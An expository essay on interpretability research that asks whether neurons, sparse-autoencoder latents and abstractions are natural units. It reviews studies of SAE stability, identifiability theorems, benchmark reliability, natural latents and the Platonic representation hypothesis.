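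**Boundary.** Each coordinate belongs to exactly one neuron, with no intermediate cases. But neurons in dense networks are poorly bounded in Simon's sense, which concerns interactions. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has more than 12,000 weights connecting it to the residual stream, which it shares with every other neuron. Sparse training makes the boundaries sharper. In Gao's sparse model, the four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network.

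Most neurons have no counterpart in models trained from different random seeds, at least in the small models tested so far. A function can survive retraining, or further training of the same model, even when the neurons responsible for it change. Findings about a particular neuron therefore usually apply to one network at one point in its training, except for universal neurons, which recur across seeds.

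**Decomposition.** A neuron fully meets this test as a unit of the network's arithmetic, because once we know its activation, the thousands of numbers that produced it make no further difference to what it contributes to the next step. The nonlinearity also divides a layer into neurons in only one way, apart from their order and scale. A polysemantic neuron fails the test as a unit of meaning, because the separate features it responds to explain more than the neuron does. There is also more than one way to divide a layer into units of meaning, since neurons and SAE latents gave equally compact accounts of how the model chooses a verb.

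## Features

Many researchers now study directions, meaning combinations of neurons in fixed proportions, and call what they find "features". The architecture determines which numbers are neurons, but it does not determine which directions are features, so researchers need a definition and a search method. They disagree about both.

### What the word means

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in 2022 without committing themselves firmly to any of them.

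The broadest definition of a feature is any function of the input. Whether a picture contains a cat is a function of the picture, but so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". The definition includes these too, although they look like mixtures of two features.

The second definition limits features to properties that people can understand, which excludes too much. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. It would be odd for that structure to become a feature only once someone understood it.

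Elhage and colleagues settled on a third definition, under which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron to. Curves qualify because curve-detecting neurons appear in many vision models. The researchers admit that the definition is slightly circular. It may also be too broad, because it sets no limit on the size of the network. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith repeats Leo Gao's observation that a wide enough SAE could learn a separate latent for every item in its data. A large enough network might likewise devote a neuron to each training example, and each example would then count as a feature.

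These definitions treat a feature as a property of the input, which is the content of a representation, but researchers also use "feature" for the vehicle, the part of the network that represents that property. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, collects examples. In a 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues described features as connected by weights, so they must be inside the network. The same paper also uses the word for parts of a dog when it mentions "dog related features, including heads".

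Pictures of dogs have something in common whether or not any network represents it, so the property a network represents (the content) is distinct from the internal element that represents it (the vehicle). Whether a network has a separate element for each property it represents is a harder question. An SAE latent is a researcher's estimate of such an element, and the estimate can be wrong.

### The linear representation hypothesis

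Most searches for features assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents each property as a direction. If two properties are present with strengths z₁ and z₂, and their directions are a₁ and a₂, the activations are z₁a₁ + z₂a₂. One well-known piece of evidence is that, in the lists of numbers that language models use for words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". A theoretical reason to expect directions is that most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a property in one step if the property has its own direction.

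In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the network adds up its features in this way, and the second is that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read each feature back. The five features that Elhage's toy model arranged in a pentagon satisfy the first claim but not quite the second, because a weighted sum that reads one feature also picks up some of its neighbours.

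Smith distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis and a further assumption:

- The weak version holds that networks represent some or many of their features as directions.
- The strong version holds that they represent all, or nearly all, of their features this way.
- The monosemanticity assumption is that each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand without studying the rest of the network.

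If the strong version and the monosemanticity assumption are both true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe the model. Anyone who hopes to show that a model is safe by checking every feature needs both to be true. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good, but he has several objections to the rest.

One problem is that nobody has an agreed list of simple concepts. It is hard to decide whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds. He also asks whether we would expect every element of an insect's mind to match a simple concept and, if not, why we should expect it of an AI model. Being easy to interpret is therefore a poor test of whether a direction is a unit. Networks could still have real internal units. For example, a network could have one direction for dogs and another for greyhounds, regardless of which concept people consider simpler.

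His example of a loop counter makes the same point with the opposite case. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but that variable does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model contained such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activated it might see no pattern and dismiss it, even though the model needed it.

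Smith also argues that a system can know something without representing it explicitly, an idea he takes from Dennett. Suppose a chess player pictures the board in her mind. Choosing a move on the imagined board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so at some point she must simply be disposed to move correctly. Her mind need not contain an explicit rule for how knights move. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched many later positions, and it may not represent the reason in any single place.

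In the AlphaZero example, the search is ordinary software that runs outside the network. The example shows that a whole system can contain knowledge that no direction in its network represents, but it is weak evidence about the inside of a language model, where Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind. His arguments show that the strong hypothesis could be false, as his title says, but don't settle whether it is. Smith later wrote that he still thought the argument was correct and that it had anticipated a shift away from the strong view.

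### Three accounts of one small network

Some researchers reserve "feature" for the basic quantities in a network's algorithm, by analogy with the variables in a program. These quantities can be hard to identify even in a tiny network whose task is completely understood.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. There are only 12,769 possible questions, so the researchers could check all of them. They found that the network turns each number into angles on several circles, represented by sines and cosines, and then has to combine the angles. The textbook formula for doing so is

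cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

The formula requires multiplication, but a layer of ReLU neurons can only add, rescale and replace negative numbers with zero. The researchers confirmed on every input that the products described the layer's output well, but they did not explain how the layer computed them. A later hypothesis was that the neurons use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 and approximate each square with straight segments. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) then found that the layer instead approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing a strip of the area under a curve.

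All three accounts fit the network's answers, but they disagree about the intermediate steps. So matching the network's answers on every possible input is not enough to identify the units of its computation. Researchers eventually worked out what the neurons were doing by studying the weights, and each revised account kept the sines and cosines of the inputs. The episode is therefore better evidence that units are hard to find than that they don't exist. With a language model, nobody can check every input, and the algorithm is unknown.

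### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its directions

An SAE takes a list of activations x, computes how strongly each of its latents is active, and uses the result to rebuild x. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder first multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. Each number in the resulting f(x) is the activity of one latent. The decoder then multiplies each latent's activity by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds these products to another set of constants to produce the reconstruction x̂.

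Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)) + αL_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, S penalises using many latents at once, often by adding up their activities (an L1 penalty), and λ sets the penalty's strength. Some designs need the last term to revive latents that have stopped responding to any input. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, since it keeps only the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

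The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity but does not measure how the network uses its activations, so a set of directions can score well without being the set that the network uses.

Smith's example of coloured shapes shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with six latents can learn exactly these directions, with two latents active for each input, such as "red" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can instead learn one direction for each combination of colour and shape. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the nine-latent SAE has only one active latent per input. Its L1 penalty is also smaller, because the activities of "red" and "square" add up to 2, while a single "red square" direction of length 1 needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41.

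The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, although by assumption the network represents only three colours and three shapes. The loss has no penalty for the number of latents, so whether the SAE learns the colours and shapes or their combinations can depend on how many latents the researcher gave it.

### SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members do not divide into smaller units. An earlier study had already given some reason to doubt that SAEs find such a set. It reported feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several latents in place of one latent in a smaller SAE. For example, one latent in a small SAE responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text.

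To study the effect of size, Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the latent in a smaller one with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called the larger SAE's latent novel if this similarity was below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma), and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

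They then moved latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, because the latent carried information that the SAE lacked. Adding a reconstruction latent tended to make them worse, because it duplicated information already in the SAE, so the researchers used these latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead. By adding and swapping latents in turn, they moved from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288, and the reconstructions improved on average at each step.

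One novel latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responds to the phrase "make sure". No latent in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity to it much above 0.3. Where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE.

The smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, though a large enough SAE might still find everything. A more serious problem is that some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "red square" resembles both "red" and "square". To see whether such latents had parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions that one of their SAEs had learned. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them.

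A meta-SAE, which is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It divided a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on the model's activations.

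This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it does not show that the network assembles "Einstein" from these parts. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts it found may miss much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so it has the same bias toward sparse descriptions that produced the nine coloured shapes.

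Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical set, and they advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. Their advice seems sensible even if canonical units exist. Software testers often group a program's possible inputs by how the program should treat them, and a list of nine coloured shapes could serve this purpose even if the program stores colour and shape separately. If the program treats every red square the same way, one test covers them all. But a list that is useful for testing can still be a wrong account of the network's algorithm.

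### Changing only the random seed

The size of an SAE affects how detailed its description can be, so some variation with size is unsurprising. Size doesn't explain variation between random seeds, however. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the initial weights.

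An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. It was run once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of latents met this standard in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

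The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities among them may partly reflect their common starting point.

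The latents that recurred were easier to interpret on average, but some that appeared only once had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and should not be taken as a list of the features a model truly uses.

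One reply is that the latents that recur are the real ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports this with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and differing only in their seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few were in between.

Removing stable latents did far more damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used unequal numbers because stable latents were active more often. Unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, and GPT-5 could identify a latent's group from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

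A latent that keeps its direction across 95 other runs is clearly not an accident of one seed, and the damage from removing it suggests that it captures something the model uses. The unstable latents still span much the same space from run to run, so the network may well have something there that single directions describe badly.

Other studies report much better agreement, partly because they measure it differently. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that consistency across runs should be a priority and reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. The score averages similarity over matched pairs, so it can be high even when a substantial minority of latents have no good match. The results below are therefore not directly comparable.

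| Study | Model | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share matched in a second run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Share matched in a second run | 42% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance of reappearing in another run | 75% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed, although broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent. The review recommends reporting stability along with reconstruction error.

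### When a list of directions is unique

Mathematicians studied a version of this problem before SAEs existed. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a condition based on the spark of a list of directions. The spark is the size of the smallest group in the list in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, there is at most one way to write an activation vector as a weighted sum of m or fewer directions from the list.

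A list that contains directions for "red", "square" and "red square" has a spark of at most 3, since the third direction is proportional to the sum of the first two. With m = 2, a unique code is guaranteed only if the spark is greater than 4. An SAE with this list could therefore encode a red square with the "red square" latent alone or with the "red" and "square" latents together.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs can have identical directions, rebuild the activations equally well and still disagree about which latents are active. This matters because researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. They also prove that both the directions and the activities are nearly unique if the reconstruction error is small, latents that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, and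 latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths.

They changed the standard design to meet these conditions. On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, 99.7% of the latents active in either of two runs were active in both. With activations from Pythia 160M, the figure was only 37.5%, slightly worse than the 39.8% for an ordinary TopK SAE, although a simpler modification reached 63%. The full design had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution. If so, the instability comes from how the SAE is trained. But Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions at all.

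Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most direct answer to Leask's team in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sums of at most K directions from a list of M, and that features occur in every combination of K with freely varying strengths. They prove that no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K directions per input. Any list with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K directions.

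The coloured shapes don't contradict this, because they violate the assumption. No shape is both red and blue, and every colour and shape is present at the same strength, so the nine combinations need only one direction per input, while the six original features need two. If the strengths varied independently, so that one square was faintly red and another strongly red, a single "red square" direction could no longer reproduce them all. Whether training favours an SAE that learns combinations therefore depends on how the properties vary in the data.

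Peng and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a small SAE should find the most common atomic features and a larger one should add rarer features. They compare this to choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for both. But to describe a tree on its own, she would need that word and a second one that means "without the pavement", so separate words for the tree and the pavement would serve her better.

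They tested this on two embedding models, which are language models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They used SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older statistical method, the overlap was mostly zero and at most 15%. Some general features split into more specific ones in medium-sized SAEs but reappeared in larger ones.

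That last result would be surprising if larger SAEs simply divided the same material more finely, and it supports the idea that common features exist independently of an SAE's size. It does not show this for everything an SAE finds. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds agree less as they get larger. This may be because larger SAEs add rarer features, which are harder to recover, but we would expect the same trend if only the common latents were real. The common features might also come from frequent patterns in the text, which could appear in any sparse description, even one of a network that had learned nothing. Repeating the comparison on a network with random weights would help to test this.

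*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that much of the existing theory starts from an assumed process that generated the data and derives the conditions under which a method can recover its components. Such theorems show that features would be unique if activations were built in the assumed way. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's activations are built that way.

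### Benchmarks and random baselines

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection. He checked whether they gave the same score when rerun with a new seed, whether scores rose as an SAE trained, and, where possible, whether they agreed with the truth on artificial data with known directions.

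Two measures, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, did badly. The first starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example that all doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the bias falls. The second removes the latents most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks that other categories can still be recognised. At some settings, both scores fell during training, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On the artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs beat it on the first measure. Scores on the second measure, at its usual setting, had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

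The most reliable measure uses 113 datasets to test whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. Even this measure did not reliably separate similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, a different variant scored best for each seed on several measures. He used only one language model for the tests during training, so the measures may behave differently on other models. Still, a researcher who chose an SAE design because of a small difference in these scores may have chosen it by luck.

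Korznikov and colleagues raise a related doubt with their partly random SAEs. These scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs for interpretability and for recognising concepts from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). In the editing test, researchers replace some of the latent activities for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

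The comparison is less damaging than it looks from these figures, because the best random baseline still had considerable room to learn. Its directions started at random values but could move until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. With directions completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. One design's reconstructions accounted for only 58% of the variation in the activations when its directions were fixed, compared with 85% when it was fully trained.

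But SAEs with completely fixed directions matched trained ones at recognising concepts in at least one setting, where both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will correlate with almost any concept, so finding a latent that responds to a concept is weak evidence that the network has a unit for it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves. The low recovery rates in their artificial data also support this reading, since most designs missed features that were certainly there.

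### The four tests applied to features

Results for latents on the dependence test range from clear success to clear failure. Some GPT-2 latents reappear with nearly every seed, and many common features in the embedding models reappear in SAEs of every larger size. Others depend on the seed, the number of latents or the sparsity penalty. Common latents usually do better on the test than rare ones, so an average over all latents hides the difference. All these SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, so agreement among them cannot test that assumption.

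Latents do worse on the boundary test, because where one latent ends can depend on which others are in the list. Paulo and Belrose describe an effect called absorption. An SAE may have a general latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent can then fail to respond to "lion", since the specific one already covers it. "Lion" still starts with L, so the exception comes from how the SAE divides words among its latents. There is a clearer boundary between latents that have a counterpart in another run and those that do not. When Paulo and Belrose plotted the similarities of matched latents, they found two separate clusters, so their threshold of 0.7 was not wholly arbitrary.

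In the experiments with different collections of text, between a quarter and three fifths of the features passed the identity test. These experiments kept the language model fixed, so they cannot show whether another model would represent the same properties. The natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts, predicts that it would.

The "Einstein" latent is a hard case for decomposition because its direction resembles a sum of others, but a compound can still have a role of its own, as water does. A researcher could test for such a role by holding the latent's activity fixed, varying its supposed parts, and checking whether the model's predictions change. Comparing directions, as the meta-SAE does, cannot answer this question. There is also no unique way yet to divide a language model's activations into features. The theorems give conditions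 under which a unique division would exist, but current SAEs do not reliably find it. In some regions of activation space, the natural unit may be a plane or a larger subspace, within which any choice of individual directions is a convention.

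## Whether different systems arrive at the same abstractions

Retraining a network from a new random seed keeps the design, data and task the same, so any of these could explain why a unit reappears. It would be stronger evidence for natural kinds if systems with different designs, senses and aims arrived at the same abstractions, since they might have little in common except the world around them. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps some information about a situation and discards the rest, as temperature does for a gas.

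The argument from convergence runs as follows:

1. Systems that differ in design and aims arrive at the same abstractions.
2. The only thing these systems share that could explain the agreement is the world they deal with.
3. If the world explains the agreement, then the world fixes these abstractions, and the describer's choices do not.
4. So these abstractions reflect divisions in the world.

Franklin-Hall's proposal about inquirers with somewhat different aims relies on a similar idea. AI researchers can build some of those inquirers and examine their internal workings.

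### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, summarizes it as the claim that some abstractions are natural in the sense that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on using them. Wentworth accepts that a system could reason in other ways, such as simulating every atom, which would be correct but take an enormous amount of computation, or using a poor abstraction and being wrong. He thinks that reasoning correctly with little computation requires the natural abstractions, and that any environment contains a discrete set of them.

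Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. (The term is broader than the "latents" of a sparse autoencoder.) Suppose that we divide our observations of a system into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once we know Λ, one part tells us nothing more about the other.
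- **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the container, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the motions of molecules on the right from those on the left. Samples of zinc fit the same description. A chemist can identify the metal from either of two pure samples, and once she knows it is zinc, she can learn little more about the second sample by testing the first. The definition may therefore explain why natural kinds support inferences.

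### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a drawer contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin that look the same. One kind lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. Someone takes out one coin, flips it 1,000 times, and then flips it 1,000 more times.

The first batch helps to predict the second, because a coin that has mostly landed heads will probably do so again. The kind of coin accounts for all of this connection, so it meets the mediation condition. It also meets the redundancy condition almost perfectly, since a 60% coin gives 500 heads or fewer in 1,000 flips less than one time in a billion. It would meet that condition much less well with batches of five flips, where the majority points to the wrong kind of coin about 32% of the time.

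Now suppose that two observers, Alice and Bob, explain the flips with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that:

- Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same two parts and assign the same probability to every outcome; and
- each observer's latent variable meets the mediation condition.

They prove that Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If she can recover her variable from either batch, both batches contain that information. Bob's variable must contain everything the batches share, so it must include hers. Conversely, Bob could memorise just the first batch, or just the second, and use that as his variable, since either would meet the mediation condition. Alice therefore has a guarantee only if each batch alone determines her variable. If both observers' variables are natural, each determines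 the other, and they differ only in their labels.

Real cases rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem also has an approximate form. Write H(Y|Z) for the average number of bits needed to specify Y to someone who knows Z, and I(X₁;X₂|Z) for the information that the two parts still share once Z is known. Then

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ_Bob) + H(Λ_Alice | X₁) + H(Λ_Alice | X₂)

The left side measures how much of Alice's variable is missing from Bob's, and the right side adds up the errors in his mediation and her redundancy.

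In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Bob uses the bias itself, and Alice uses whichever side came up more often in the first batch of 1,000. The first term is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The second is zero because the first batch settles its own majority. The third is 0.058 bits, since the second batch has a different majority only about 1.8% of the time, nearly always when the coin is close to fair. Someone who knows the bias is therefore missing at most 0.058 bits of Alice's variable. (Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice, which gives a looser limit of about 0.12 bits.)

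The translation does not work in reverse, because Alice cannot tell whether a coin's bias is 0.6 or 0.9 just from knowing that it mostly lands heads. Her variable, the majority, captures only about one of the nearly four bits of information the two batches share, so it is not a natural latent here. In the drawer with two kinds of coin, the same variable captures practically everything the batches share, because there is a gap between the kinds.

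The theorem guarantees that translation is possible, but not that two systems will use the same abstraction. If Bob has memorised the first batch, we can calculate the kind of coin from his memory, but he may never have calculated it himself. A researcher who examined a network like Bob might find no internal element that stands for the kind of coin. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents anyway, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that meets the mediation condition. This argument seems plausible, but it is informal and not part of the proof.

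A looser definition of a natural latent requires only that, once we have seen one part, the other adds little to what we know about the latent variable. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Seeing one tells us about as much as seeing both, though neither reveals the exact temperature. The post presented a proof that whenever a variable meets the looser definition, some variable approximately meets the stricter one. In this example, the stricter variable would be something like "cold enough" or "not cold enough". A step in the proof was invalid, but in August 2026 Lorell used AI models to produce a new proof, which a computer has checked. It guarantees that the stricter variable's total error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's.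 Others soon reduced this factor to 96, but the guarantee is still useful only when the original error is very small. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2.

### Observers who track different things

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when systems converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A robot with a black-and-white camera will not form the abstraction "blue", however long it explores a colourful world. A system with unlimited memory may not need abstractions, since it can store a separate instruction for every situation.

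The essay's main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each initially black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around the grid and changes the colours. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores for making a black square in the middle with a white rim. The two players see the same grid through the same sensors and differ only in their goals. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the abstraction "top half" and the second "middle square".

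Wentworth replied in a comment that convergence requires similar environments but not similar senses or goals. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet they found both abstractions useful as their abilities grew. He does require that the goals reward general-purpose abilities and that the system acquire them. If such systems still failed to converge because their goals differed, he would count that as evidence against his hypothesis.

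The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Its starting colours are random, so no part of the grid gives information about another. There is no natural latent for the players to find, and the only structure comes from their goals. Another commenter points out that if both players used the same grid, each would have to understand the other's abstraction to predict what would happen to the pixels. But Wentworth's condition about general-purpose abilities makes his hypothesis harder to test, because if two systems disagree, a defender can always say that one was not capable enough. A fair test would need a measure of general ability that does not depend on whether the systems agree.

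A related objection is that the pressure of a gas seems natural because people care about large-scale behaviour. Pressure hardly helps someone predict where one particular molecule will be in an hour. However, the motion of molecules is chaotic, so even an observer who cares about that molecule cannot use ordinary measurements to predict its position any better than pressure, volume and temperature do. An observer with vastly more precise instruments might have a better summary, so what counts as a good summary depends partly on what the observer can measure. Within a given range of precision, though, the gas itself limits which summaries are good.

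Crustaceans have evolved a crab-like body at least five separate times, presumably because it works better than most other shapes in many of the places where they live. The world can limit the choice of abstractions in a similar way. People can define any summary they like, such as the average position of every third molecule, but most summaries predict nothing of interest.

The example also shows a difficulty with the argument from convergence. All these crabs descend from crustaceans that already had ten legs and a hard shell, so the repeated result depends on a shared starting point as well as on the environment. The eyes of octopuses and humans are better evidence of what the environment requires, because both have a lens that focuses an image on a retina even though their last common ancestor had much simpler eyes. For AI systems, too, the strength of the evidence from convergence depends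 on how different they were to begin with.

### From curve detectors to a shared model of reality

Researchers first looked for convergence among vision models. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks form similar features and similar circuits connecting them, which they called universality. They had found curve detectors in several vision models but presented the general claim as speculation.

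Stitching is a more direct test of whether two networks are compatible. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trainable adaptor and test whether the combination still works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 study that did this successfully with one network trained on pictures of objects and another trained on pictures of places. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

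Huh and colleagues made the much broader proposal that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this model after Plato, who compared people to prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene. The researchers suggested that networks converge because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer options.

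Nobody can compare the activations of two networks number by number, because the numbers have different meanings in each. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each picture i in a collection of n, they found the k pictures whose activations in a vision model were most similar to its own. They did the same for the captions in a language model, and then measured the overlap:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_vision(i) ∩ N_language(i)| / k

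Here N(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i. If a picture of a ferry has ten neighbours in the vision model, and three of their captions are among the ten neighbours of the ferry's caption in the language model, that item scores 0.3. With 1,024 items and k = 10, unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were also more alike. In a test on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, although the language models had usually not been trained on images, nor the vision models on text. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis with tests that allow several captions for one picture and several pictures for one caption.

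### What the similarity scores measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Wide layers produce more chance correlations, particularly when there are few items to compare. Some of the models they tested had eight times as many dimensions as there were pictures. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With more layers, a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

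To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole search, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score, compares the similarities among all pairs of items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

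You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think that this conclusion mixes up two differences between the measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and takes distances into account. They therefore built a score that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, then checks which links the two models share. Agreement on this score also rose with capability after correction. When the researchers required the lengths of the links to match as well, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The models thus seem to agree on which items are related across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart they are.

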